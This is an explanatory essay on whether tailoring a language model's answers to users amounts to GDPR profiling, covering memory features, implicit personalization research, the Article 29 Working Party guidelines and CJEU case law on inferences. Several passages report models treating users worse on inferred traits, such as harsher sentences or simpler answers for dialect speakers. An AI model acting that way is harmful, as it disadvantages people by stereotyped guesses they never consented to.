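# When tailoring a language model's answers to the user counts as profiling

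## How a language model comes to answer different users differently

A large language model is a computer program that writes new text using statistical patterns it has extracted from a vast body of existing text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on such models. Two people who ask the same assistant the same question often get different answers, partly because the software usually picks at random among several plausible wordings, and partly because the model has received different information about each person, such as a stated profession, a note saved last month, or a way of spelling.

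Personalization means adapting an answer to the particular user, whether or not the user asked for it. European data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, and it attaches duties to such processing. How far the two overlap depends on what a system does with information about its users and on how one reads the law.

### What goes into an answer

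A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far, called its context, to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the step. The output therefore depends on everything in the context. Making a model's output depend on a piece of information, which may be a trait of the user, is called conditioning. The model processes the question and facts about the person asking it in the same way, as text, so a line that has no bearing on the question can still change the answer.

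The context usually contains more than the user typed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages from different sources: OpenAI itself, the developer who built the application, the user, the assistant's earlier replies, and tools such as a web browser. Users typically see their own messages and the replies, and may not know that the company's or the developer's messages exist. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software also cuts part of it, possibly without the user knowing. So a user trying to understand an answer often cannot reconstruct the input that produced it.

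*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that signals the same user trait to a model in several ways. In the base question, someone who has had unexplained weight loss for two days asks whether to see a doctor. One version adds a memory note before the question giving the user's name as Tyrone, and another adds a note stating that the user is a Black male. A third begins with an earlier exchange about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric drive. The last rewrites the question in African American Vernacular English, so that it opens with "I done had". The researchers chose health questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, so any difference between the model's answers comes from the cue.

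In ordinary use, traits arrive by much the same routes:

- The user states the trait. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, gives "I'm vegetarian" as an example.
- The company that deploys the model supplies it. A developer can write in a message the user never sees that the customers are schoolchildren, or paste in a description of one particular customer. OpenAI's own rules for its models can also vary with characteristics of the user such as age.
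- A saved memory carries it over from another day. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected applications such as Gmail, and sometimes on the name attached to the account.
- Earlier conversation contains it, either further up in the same chat or in an old one that the service looks up. In the example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user who once mentioned liking Thai food later asks what to have for lunch.
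- The user's text gives it away through dialect, spelling, a name at the bottom of a letter, or the choice of topic.

Memory has changed the most. When OpenAI introduced it in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote notes during the conversation and needed a strong prompt, such as a request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also gone through past chats and compiled what seems useful without the user asking. The 2026 version builds the whole memory on that process. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure from "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT gives a generic shopping list without memory, but with memory it names the user's camera, housing and two flash units and recommends a particular trigger.

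Researchers tend to prefer explicit cues, such as a sentence stating the user's gender, because they are easy to control. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) points out that a model in real use often has a name or a conversation history to go on, and much less often such a sentence. Explicit cues also produce stronger effects in that study, so a test that uses only them may overstate the effect on a typical user.

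### Implicit personalization

The last route on the list, through cues, is called implicit personalization. The model adapts its answer to cues in the user's text when the user has stated no trait. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) opens with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American, for whom the ball is brown. If the user writes "colour" instead, the question calls for the answer "black and white". *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) gives examples closer to daily chat, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" and a question about playground games.

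Jin and colleagues distinguish a prompt's meaning from the signs it carries of the writer's background, either of which can affect the reply. To isolate the effect of background, they rewrite the prompt in another style, keep its meaning fixed, and compare the two replies. They judge separately whether an effect is good or bad. They count it as a benefit when the assistant understands which sport a user means by "football", and as a harm when a student gets a worse essay because they write in African American English or as a second-language speaker.

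They define implicit personalization as first inferring the user's background and then tailoring the response to it. The comparison cannot confirm the inference step, because it measures only how the answer changes with the wording of the prompt. A model might well infer something like "this user is American", but it might also have learned that texts with "color" in them tend to describe brown footballs, without representing the user at all.

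A speaker's voice can convey age and gender as well as words, and *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested whether speech models adapt their answers to these cues. The models made little use of the voice, although they adapted readily to gender once someone stated it. Their answers leaned toward a style suited to children, but the study attributes this mostly to the tendencies of the underlying text model, and suggests that training on speech favours chatty answers whoever is talking.

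### Activations and linear probes

One way to look for the missing step is to examine the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model whose internals anyone can inspect, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers per list. The numbers are unlabeled, so to find out whether they carry information such as the user's gender, researchers collect many texts for which they already know the user's gender and record the activations. They then train a very simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict gender from the activations. If the probe also does well on texts it has not seen, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

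Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives two reasons why that result is weaker than it sounds. First, the text may reveal the answer, so that a crude word count could score as well as the probe. The probe's success would then tell us little about what the model has inferred. Second, the model might not use the information that a probe can find.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) gives an example of information that is present in a model's activations but doesn't affect its answers. The study used 1,034 prompts, each written in two styles associated with gender and signed with male or female names. A probe on the Llama model's activations identified the gender of the name at most about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The name made no difference to the model's output, but the style of the wording did. To establish that a model uses information in its activations, researchers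 have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Yan and colleagues do this by ablation, which removes one direction from the activations.

A user model is the information a system holds about a user that can shape its answers. It may be a written note or a pattern in the model's activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the inferences a model makes about the user during a conversation. The broader sense is more useful here because the law has to deal with both notes and activations, and users can open and correct only the notes.

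### The vocabulary of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on handling information about people. Under Article 3, it also applies to companies outside the Union that offer goods or services to people in the Union, even for free, or monitor their behaviour there. The GDPR can therefore apply to a free chatbot run from California.

Article 4(1) of the GDPR counts "any information" as personal data if it relates to a human being whom someone has identified or could identify. The law calls this person the data subject. A name or an account number can identify someone, and so can a combination of details about their health, finances or culture. The information need not be true. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of an online training course, notes that a model's output about an identifiable person may be personal data even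 when the model has made it up. Processing covers almost anything done with such data, including collecting, storing and adapting them.

The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's behalf. These roles can be hard to assign with language models. According to the training chapter, the company that builds a model will probably be the controller for personal data in the training set. An organization that then uses the model has its own GDPR duties. It knows the setting in which people will use the model, which the builder does not, but usually only the builder can alter the model.

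These definitions are under review. On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on a package of amendments, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament at that point.

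### Using a trait, inferring it, judging by it

Arguments about personalization often conflate using a trait, inferring one, and judging a person, though each can occur without the others. An assistant that suggests lentils to a self-declared vegetarian uses a trait the user supplied. A system infers when it concludes something the user did not say. The study of language model circuits made this inference explicit by giving its model a synthetic user's remarks about the gym and lifting heavy weights, then having it fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style biography. Judging means assessing the person, for instance as a credit risk or job candidate. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which dialect alone led models to propose harsher sentences for hypothetical defendants and to assign speakers less prestigious jobs.

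A system can do any of these without the others. A bank's software can judge an applicant on declared income without inferring anything about religion or health. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied how personalized assistants affect people over time. The researchers put summaries of past chats or a survey-based description of the participant into the model's instructions, and told the model to use these but not to speculate further. They call acting on inferred traits "second-order personalising" and say that leaving it out is an important gap in their study.

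Models are not necessarily good at inferring users' demographics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested whether Kimi K2.6, a frontier reasoning model, could assign users to demographic groups from their conversations. The model did no better than a rule that always names the most common group, except on gender and English proficiency. A poor guess can still change an answer, and an answer based on a wrong guess is not obviously better than one based on a correct guess.

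### Six cases

The following cases differ in who supplies the trait, whether the system infers anything, and what happens to the person afterwards.

1. A nurse tells an assistant that she is a nurse and asks for clinical detail, say the maximum dose of a painkiller for a patient with kidney disease. The assistant gives figures it might have wrapped in warnings for someone else. She offered the trait in order to get this kind of answer, and the assistant has no means of checking it.

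2. A user asks how compound interest works, in text full of misspellings or in a regional dialect, and gets a simpler answer than a user with standard spelling would. The user has stated no trait and asked for no simplification. Neither the user nor an onlooker can tell from the answer whether the model formed any view of the user's education.

3. An assistant saves a note that the user likes a certain band. The user may have asked for this, or a background process may have picked it up from a chat about concert tickets. The content is trivial, but the note stays with the account and can colour later answers.

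4. A chat service selects advertisements from conversations. In the example from Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, someone asks for help choosing a mattress and an advertisement appears beside the reply, picked by the current topic, rough location and type of device. With personalization switched on, past chats, memories and earlier clicks can feed the choice as well, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, which adds that personalized advertisements are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. OpenAI runs the selection on a separate system, so the answer itself stays the same.

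5. A service estimates whether a user is a minor. ChatGPT has done this since January 2026, as reported by Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. The signals in OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* include general topics of conversation, times of day and the age of the account. An account that looks like a minor's gets extra restrictions on sensitive content, even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth, and an adult can lift them by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document.

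6. A bank or an employer has a model assess an applicant. The model reads a loan file or a CV and returns a score, a ranking or a summary, which a member of staff may study closely or merely wave through. Here the person with something at stake is not the user at all. The applicant may never type a word to the model, and may not know that one was involved.

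## What the GDPR definition of profiling requires

Few dispute that a bank is profiling a loan applicant when it uses software to score them. It is much less clear whether an assistant is profiling a user who misspells words when it explains compound interest to them more simply. The answer depends largely on the verb "evaluate" in the GDPR's definition.

Article 4(4) defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". This includes "in particular" analysing or predicting how well someone performs at work, their economic situation and health, their interests and personal preferences, how reliable they are, how they behave, and their location or movements.

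The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, the main official commentary, divide the definition into three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the objective of evaluating personal aspects of a natural person. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, adopted the guidelines in 2017 and revised them in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party in May 2018 and endorsed the guidelines.

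The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU is the final authority on what the definition means. Its best-known ruling on the subject, from 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. All sides accepted that scoring people's creditworthiness was profiling, so the Court did not need to examine what "evaluate" means.

### Automated processing

The words "any form" make the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) broad. Unlike Article 22, which restricts certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing, Article 4(4) does not include the word "solely". The Article 29 Working Party concludes that human involvement does not necessarily take an activity outside the definition. In its example, a bank looks at a borrower's credit score before granting a mortgage, and its staff contribute meaningfully to the decision. The decision can still involve profiling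 even though it is not solely automated.

A lawyer's commentary, *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)*, is stricter and requires that the evaluation itself run without material human involvement. Under both views the mortgage score counts as profiling, because software computes it before the staff see it. The views differ when a recruiter and a model write an assessment of a candidate together, each revising the other's draft. The Working Party's view fits the words "any form" better. The difference rarely matters with a chat assistant, since nobody at the company helps write the reply.

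### Personal data

Under Article 4(4), the input data must relate to an identifiable person, as messages typed into a logged-in account usually do, but the output need not. An explanation of compound interest, for example, contains nothing about the person who asked for it, but the assistant may have used personal data to decide how simple to make it.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has draft guidelines on systems built around language models. According to Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, the Council warns in the August 2026 revision that such a system may process personal data in intermediate steps even when neither the initial input nor the final output contains any. Reading a transcript is therefore not enough to rule out profiling.

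### The list of personal aspects

The words "in particular" make the list open, so characteristics it doesn't mention, such as age, sex, education and command of English, can still count as personal aspects. A service therefore doesn't fall outside the definition just because it only estimates a user's age. For a chat assistant, the most important entries are preferences and interests, because a personalized answer usually tries to match them. Ordinary use also involves other entries, since a question about symptoms concerns health and login times concern behaviour.

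In Article 4(4), the words "in particular" stand directly before "to analyse or predict", so analysing and predicting look like examples of evaluating. This can be read in two ways. On one reading, any prediction of a person's interests is an evaluation, and no further condition applies. On the other, the general term limits its examples, so predicting someone's interests is profiling only when the prediction serves to evaluate that person. A park rule against using balls "to annoy visitors, in particular to hit them" has the same ambiguity. It might cover every hit, or only the hits that annoy somebody, which would allow a game of dodgeball.

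The list does help clarify what "evaluating" can mean. In everyday English, evaluating people often means grading them. That sense fits performance at work and reliability, but it hardly fits location or movements. Software that predicts that someone will be at the railway station at eight is only estimating a fact. Evaluation therefore has to include estimates of fact as well as judgments of merit, or part of the list would be pointless. The other language versions of the GDPR, which have equal authority, do not settle the matter, because the French *évaluer* readily covers estimating a quantity, while the German *bewerten* is closer to grading.

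### What the recitals add

Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help to interpret its articles but are not binding. Recital 24 concerns companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. In this recital, monitoring means tracking people on the internet, and one relevant factor is whether profiling might follow, particularly to take decisions about them or to analyse or predict "her or his personal preferences, behaviours and attitudes". Tracking and profiling are thus separate steps, and a log of what someone typed is not yet an evaluation of them. Decisions are also only one possible purpose of profiling, so a service can profile its users without deciding anything about them.

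Recital 71, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), deals with automated decisions. Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention, both of which are decisions about a person. It also restates the definition of profiling in slightly different words. Article 4(4) refers to the use of data "to evaluate", which suggests a purpose. Recital 71 refers to processing "evaluating the personal aspects" of a person, which could describe what the processing does, whatever anybody intended. The two wordings lead to different results for a system that evaluates people without anyone having asked it to, although the drafters may have meant nothing by the change, and an article outranks a recital.

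### The 2017 draft and the 2018 text

The Working Party changed its position on "evaluate" between the draft and final versions of its guidelines. The change is clearest in the passage about sorting people by age, sex or height.

The Article 29 Working Party wrote in its draft of October 2017 that simply assessing or classifying people by their characteristics "could be considered profiling, regardless of any predictive purpose". In the final text of February 2018, it wrote that a simple classification "does not necessarily lead to profiling" and that it depends on the purpose of the classification. It added the example of a business that sorts its customers by age or gender for a statistical overview, without predicting or concluding anything about any one of them. This is not profiling, because the business does not set out to assess individuals.

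Other edits support the same reading. The final version adds that the word "evaluating" suggests "some form of assessment or judgement about a person". The draft described profiling as "analysing" people's characteristics to place them in a category, and the final version changes that word to "evaluating". The draft also treated collecting data, finding correlations and applying them to an individual as activities that each met the definition. The final version requires only that a controller who carries out profiling comply with the GDPR at all of those stages.

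Much of the final guidelines still supports a wide definition. The customer statistics are aggregates, whereas an assistant that answers a fourteen-year-old differently from an adult applies age to one person. The Working Party also kept its example of a data broker that compiles information about people, sorts them into segments and sells the result to companies for targeting. The broker is profiling because it categorises people by their interests, which it can do without judging them favourably or unfavourably. The introduction lists tailoring products and services to individual needs among the commercial uses of profiling and automated decisions. It also warns that profiling can restrict people's choice of books, music or news to what the system suggests they like.

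Inference may not be necessary either. Both versions note that a 2010 Council of Europe recommendation on profiling excludes processing without inference, and that the GDPR's definition is not identical. On that basis, a service could profile someone by evaluating them using only traits they had stated.

The Working Party writes that speeding fines based purely on camera evidence do not necessarily involve profiling. They do if the authority monitors a driver's habits over time and sets the amount by an assessment that includes factors such as repeat offences and other recent violations. A reply to a single message is like a fine based only on the camera, while a reply that draws on months of saved conversations is like a fine based on monitoring. The comparison is loose because the definition sets no minimum duration for profiling.

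### Guidance since 2018

The EDPB still relies on the 2018 text, and its *Work Programme 2026–2027* (2026) lists no update of it. The programme's item on generative AI is about data scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. The EDPB's resulting *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover collecting data to train models, not how a finished model treats its users. The programme also plans joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits together with the EU's AI Act.

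The closest thing to newer guidance on profiling is the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to offer at least one non-profiling option for their recommender system, the software that selects and orders what users see. Under the final version of the guidelines, from September 2026, a platform should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile a user while that user has this option switched on. In the consultation version, the EDPB (2025) also observed that platforms that gather users' preferences to show them matching advertisements "often conduct profiling".

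The word "often" allows for contextual advertisements, which are chosen to match the page rather than the person. Even so, this guidance is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluating someone means passing judgment on them, because ranking posts in a feed by a user's likely interest passes judgment on no one. A chatbot is only partly comparable, since it composes an answer to a question, while the feed selects existing posts by their appeal to the user.

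Other regulators have addressed related issues but have not answered this question. On 4 December 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises several global technology companies on behalf of the whole EU, published its *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026). The Commission had obtained commitments from companies not to train models on private communications. The statement covers only training, and the Commission will continue to assess other issues that personalized tools raise. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) name profiling among the risks of systems built on language models, but they interpret the Council's own treaty, Convention 108, and would not change the GDPR even once adopted. A company that wants to know whether adapting its chatbot's answers is profiling therefore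 has to rely mainly on guidelines that predate ChatGPT by more than four years.

### Two readings of "evaluate"

On the narrow reading, profiling needs an assessment of the person as its objective. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Article 4(4) covers the use of personal data *to* evaluate, and the Working Party treats this as a condition about the objective of the processing.
2. To evaluate people is to arrive at some finding about them, such as that they are a poor credit risk or likely to resign.
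3. A language model computes which words are likely to come next, and the controller wants a good answer to the user's question. Neither of these is a search for findings about the user.
4. So an answer adapted to the user is not profiling, unless the controller has given the model the task of assessing the user.

The lawyer's commentary, *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)*, supports the second premise. It states that processing counts as profiling only if it is "directed at obtaining statements about a person", whether about the present or the future.

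The problem is the third premise, which would exempt far too much. A credit scoring model computes a number with a formula chosen to keep its errors on past loans small, and an advertising model estimates the probability of a click. Described this way, neither evaluates anybody, yet credit scoring is the standard example of profiling because of what lenders use the number for. "It only predicts the next word" likewise describes the mathematics, not what the controller uses it for.

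Unlike a credit score, the next word in an explanation of compound interest is not about a person. But the model may have estimated the reader's education while producing that word, and that estimate would be about a person in the same way as the score. Under the GDPR, processing can be a single operation on data or a series of them, so a regulator could examine the estimate on its own. Whether the model makes such an estimate is a question of fact, and the football example shows that it need not.

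The broad reading starts from the examples in the definition:

1. Analysing and predicting are examples of evaluating.
2. Preferences, interests and behaviour are personal aspects.
3. To adapt an answer to a user, a system has to predict, at least implicitly, what this user wants, knows or is likely to do.
4. Article 4(4) requires no stored profile, no decision and no human being who reads the prediction.
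5. So any automated use of personal data to adapt an answer to the user is profiling.

If predicting what a user wants is enough for profiling, the word "evaluate" adds almost nothing to the definition. Every useful answer rests on some guess about what the user wants. A website that opens in French because the visitor's browser requests French has predicted a preference, and a spelling corrector predicts which word someone meant. If these count as profiling whenever the data are personal, the term covers most interactive software, and the second half of the definition is unnecessary. The Working Party's phrase "assessment or judgement about a person" also fits a spelling corrector poorly.

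Supporters of the broad reading can answer that it does little harm, because the strictest rules, in Article 22, apply only to decisions with serious effects. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the drafters chose a broad definition. The legislative history is weak evidence that they did not. According to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the GDPR*, an overview by an association of privacy professionals, the profiling provisions were hotly contested, and the final restrictions were narrower than those first proposed. But the legislators could have narrowed the restrictions without narrowing the definition much.

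The third premise of the broad argument is also less secure than it looks. When a user asks for a short answer, an assistant that gives one is following an instruction and does not need to predict a preference. The broad reading is much more convincing when the assistant goes beyond the request and relies on something it has inferred about the user.

An intermediate reading seems to fit the materials best, on which estimating a fact or a preference counts as an evaluation provided that someone uses the data in order to make that estimate and act on it. Location and movements, the data broker and the personalized feed all suggest that an evaluation need not be a verdict. The customer statistics and the Working Party's insistence on an objective suggest that not everything that depends on user data is an evaluation. The intermediate reading still leaves open whose objective matters when a model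 makes the estimate unprompted.

### Whose objective counts

The relevant purpose is presumably the controller's, since the controller sets the purposes of the processing. Software has no purposes in this legal sense, and the Article 29 Working Party's example of the customer statistics depends on what the business wants to know. But a controller's own description of its purpose cannot be conclusive, or a lender could avoid the definition by calling its scoring system customer care. The Working Party takes a similar approach to human involvement, saying that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" it, for instance by having staff routinely apply automatic profiles without any influence on the result.

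The alternative is to look at what the system does. The law on sensitive data offers a precedent, which EDPB (2025) takes from the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *Meta Platforms*. If processing reveals sensitive information, it does not matter whether the controller was trying to obtain it, or even whether it is correct. A user whose assistant has wrongly assumed they are uneducated might reasonably want the same rule for profiling, since the simplified answer is just as annoying whatever the company intended.

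The precedent doesn't fully fit profiling, however. Article 9 of the GDPR protects data "revealing" things like religious beliefs, and data can reveal something without anyone intending it. Article 4(4) concerns the use of data *to evaluate* someone, which is harder to do by accident. Because the definition requires use, a test based on what the system does would also need evidence that the system uses what it infers. Finding a trait with a probe would not be enough if the trait leaves the answers unchanged, as the gender of the names does in *It's How You Ask*.

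A controller may have no interest in its users' traits and then learn that its model infers them. Suppose a company runs a homework assistant whose only purpose, as far as anyone there knows, is to answer school questions. An internal test finds that pupils who write in dialect get shorter and simpler answers, and further work traces this to the model's estimate of their ability. Before the test, the company could honestly deny that it was trying to evaluate anyone. It could still deny this afterwards if it retrained the model to remove the effect, because it would be treating the estimate as a fault. But if it started advertising an assistant that adapts to each pupil's level, estimating pupils' ability would have become part of what it uses their messages for.

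The hard case is a company that reads the test report, notices that pupils seem satisfied, and changes nothing. Foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it, but the company may gain a good deal from simpler answers if they please pupils and bring them back. A controller determines the means of processing as well as the purposes. Once the company knows that the estimate of ability helps to produce the answers it wants, and keeps it for that reason, the estimate is one of its chosen means, and the company can no longer plausibly say that it does not evaluate its users.

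If an inference contributes nothing the company wants, merely knowing about it probably does not make it profiling, although the GDPR's general duties, such as fairness, still apply. But a rule that depends on what the company knows gives the company a reason not to test its product. A regulator could reduce that incentive by asking what the company should have known about the product.

### One exchange, step by step

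A logged-in user writes that they have just finished another night shift and asks for a cheap dinner they can make in twenty minutes. The assistant gives a recipe for egg fried rice, then suggests skipping coffee and keeping the bedroom dark because the user will be sleeping in daylight.

The processing is automated, since software composed the reply. It uses personal data, because the account identifies the user and the message describes their work. The recipe and the sleep advice differ in whether they involve evaluation, the remaining requirement.

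The recipe meets two conditions that the user set, a price and a time. The assistant could have given it to anyone who asked for a cheap, quick dinner, without forming any view of the person. This is clearly not profiling on the narrow reading, and even on the broad reading it is hard to find a prediction about the user in it. The sleep advice, by contrast, rests on a prediction that this user will go to bed during the day. That makes it profiling on the broad reading, but not on the narrow one, because nobody was trying to find out when the user sleeps. On the intermediate reading, it depends on whether the company means its assistant to anticipate users' needs from what it can work out about them, as a company that sells a "personal" assistant presumably does.

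Suppose next that a background process saves the note "works nights, short of money" for use in later conversations. The user never mentioned being short of money, and people with plenty of money also cook cheap dinners. The note only describes the user, and its second half is a conclusion about their economic situation. This would probably be profiling even under the narrow reading. If the company only counts how many users ask for cheap dinners each week, and draws no conclusion about any of them, it is not profiling anyone, just as the business that sorts its customers by age for an overview is not.

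## When an inference about a user is personal or sensitive data

The saved note "works nights, short of money" combines something the user said with something the system guessed. Profiling requires personal data, which the user's messages already provide, so a service can profile the user whatever the legal status of its guess. That status determines whether the user can ask to see the guess or have it corrected, and whether the GDPR's stricter rules on sensitive data apply to it.

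A language model's guess about a user can fall under the GDPR even if it is never stored, because storage is only one kind of processing and Article 2(1) requires a filing system only where the processing is not automated. Under Article 4(1), the guess is personal data if it is information "relating to" an identifiable person. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has interpreted "relating to" in disputes over immigration files, an exam script and some shareholders' comments.

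### Legal analysis and exam marks

In *YS and Others* (2014), three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the "minute", an internal document in which a case worker explains the reasoning behind a decision. The CJEU held that the facts about an applicant in the minute, such as nationality, religion and language, are personal data, but that the legal analysis in itself is not. It regarded the analysis as, at most, information about how the authority applied the law to the applicant's situation. Applicants cannot check the analysis and have it corrected as they can a date of birth. The Court concluded that access to the analysis would serve open government rather than privacy.

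The European Commission and several governments had argued that an analysis based on one person's characteristics is about that person. A 2014 post on the legal blog EU Law Analysis described the Court's treatment of the data protection issues as "not very convincing".

Even under *YS*, most guesses about users look more like the facts than the legal analysis. A guess that a user is short of money is true or false, and the user is best placed to check it. The assistant's reasoning is closer to legal analysis when the nurse asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller. If the developer allows exact doses for health professionals, the assistant has to apply that rule by working out whether it covers her request.

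Three years later the Court took a much wider view. Mr Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, asked the accountancy institute for his data, but it withheld his exam script. In *Nowak*, the CJEU (2017) held that both his answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data. The Court read "any information" in the definition of personal data to include opinions and assessments, provided that their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The comments met all three criteria. They contained the examiner's view of Nowak's knowledge, their purpose was to record an evaluation of him, and they could affect his chances of entering the profession.

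Information relates to a person if at least one of three things links it to them: its content, its purpose or its effect. A model's estimate that a pupil is weak at fractions relates to the pupil by its content, even if the estimate is only an opinion. An internal code that only triggers shorter answers has less obvious content, but it could still relate to the pupil by its effect.

In *Nowak*, the Court also clarified what correcting an assessment means. Candidates cannot correct their wrong answers, because the errors show what the exam was meant to measure, but they can object if somebody has mixed up the scripts. A user could similarly correct the inference "short of money" if it was false. The Court added that whether something is personal data cannot depend on the rights of access and correction that would follow. This is hard to reconcile with *YS*, where the Court used those rights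 to help decide what personal data are. But the Court distinguished *YS* and did not overrule it. A company can therefore still cite *YS* to argue that a model's reasoning about how to answer is not personal data, though it could hardly do so for a conclusion about the user. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two legal scholars, have proposed a separate right to reasonable inferences.

### The author of an opinion and the person it describes

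*EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, collected the comments and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which mirrors the GDPR.

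The Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (CJEU, 2025), summarises three findings. The comments related to the people who wrote them, without any need to examine content, purpose or effect, because a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to whoever holds it. Coded data are not always personal data for everyone, since a recipient may be unable to tell whom they concern. However, the duty to inform people about the use of their data depends on whether the controller could identify them when it collected the data.

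Under the first finding, the opinions that users express in a chat are personal data about them. The finding does not cover a model's guess about a user, because the user did not express it. Burges Salmon's *Pseudonymised data*, a law firm's note, compares the finding with *Nowak*, where the examiner's comments also related to the examiner as their author. A language model is not a natural person, so its guess has no such author. To be personal data, the guess must relate to the user through its content, purpose or effect, as most guesses about users easily do.

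The second finding matters when several companies are involved. Suppose a coaching app sends its users' messages to an outside model provider under random codes, and the model infers that one user has anxiety. The inference is personal data for the app company, which can match the code to an account. It may not be personal data for the provider, although users often reveal who they are in their messages. *When data relate to us* (2025), by the digital rights group EDRi, treats coded data as personal data because someone could still re-identify the people concerned. That goes further than the Court, which makes the answer depend on the circumstances and on who holds the data.

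### A credit score and the statistics behind it

A guess about one user rests on patterns in data about many other people. An Austrian ruling on credit scores helps to separate the guess from the patterns. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that a consumer asked a credit agency in 2021 for the data it held on him. He argued that the statistics behind his score were also his personal data, because the agency had chosen them based on his age and place of residence. A lower court agreed in November 2025 and ordered the agency to disclose the statistics.

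On 11 June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that part of the judgment. It held that a score assigned to one person is personal data even if it is only a probability or is wrong. General economic statistics do not become data about that person merely because the agency used them to calculate the score. The court relied on earlier Austrian cases in which estimates of party preference assigned to individuals were personal data, but an election analysis that said nothing about any identifiable voter was not.

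Suppose a model has learned that people who ask about cheap dinners are often short of money. This is a statistic about a group. When the assistant applies it to a logged-in user and concludes that this user is short of money, the conclusion is data about one person. The user could demand to see that conclusion but, on the Austrian court's reasoning, not the pattern behind it.

The ruling did not decide whether the agency had to explain its scoring under a separate right to information about the logic of automated decisions. In a parallel case on the same day, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (2026) held that this right applies only to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22.

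### Sensitive data by deduction

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Gender, age, education and income are not among them. A guess that a user is a woman or left school early may therefore be personal data without being special category data.

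In *OT*, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice held that Article 9's stronger protection also covers data liable to reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, according to Crowell & Moring's *Processing of Personal Data That May Indirectly Reveal Sensitive Information* (2022). The case concerned a Lithuanian ethics commission that published declarations of private interests on its website. A declaration could name the person's spouse or partner, and a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name.

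In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies regardless of the controller's intention or the accuracy of the information. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) also cites the case's ruling on mixed data. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public, but it requires that they clearly intended to make the data accessible to the general public, which someone who confides in a chatbot has not done.

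*Lindenapotheke* (2024) was about a pharmacy that sold medicines through an online marketplace. The Court held that customers' order details were health data even when the medicine needed no prescription. It was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer, though the customer might have been buying for somebody else.

Some lawyers read these judgments very broadly. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* states that the "mere possibility" of inferring a protected characteristic triggers the prohibition. In a note on Mondaq, a law firm discusses a later judgment about an allegedly false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court required the website that published it to check for sensitive data before publication. The firm applies this reasoning to targeted advertising, where an interest or audience segment can hint at someone's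 health or beliefs. That extension is the firm's own, since the advertisement in the judgment made an explicit claim about the woman.

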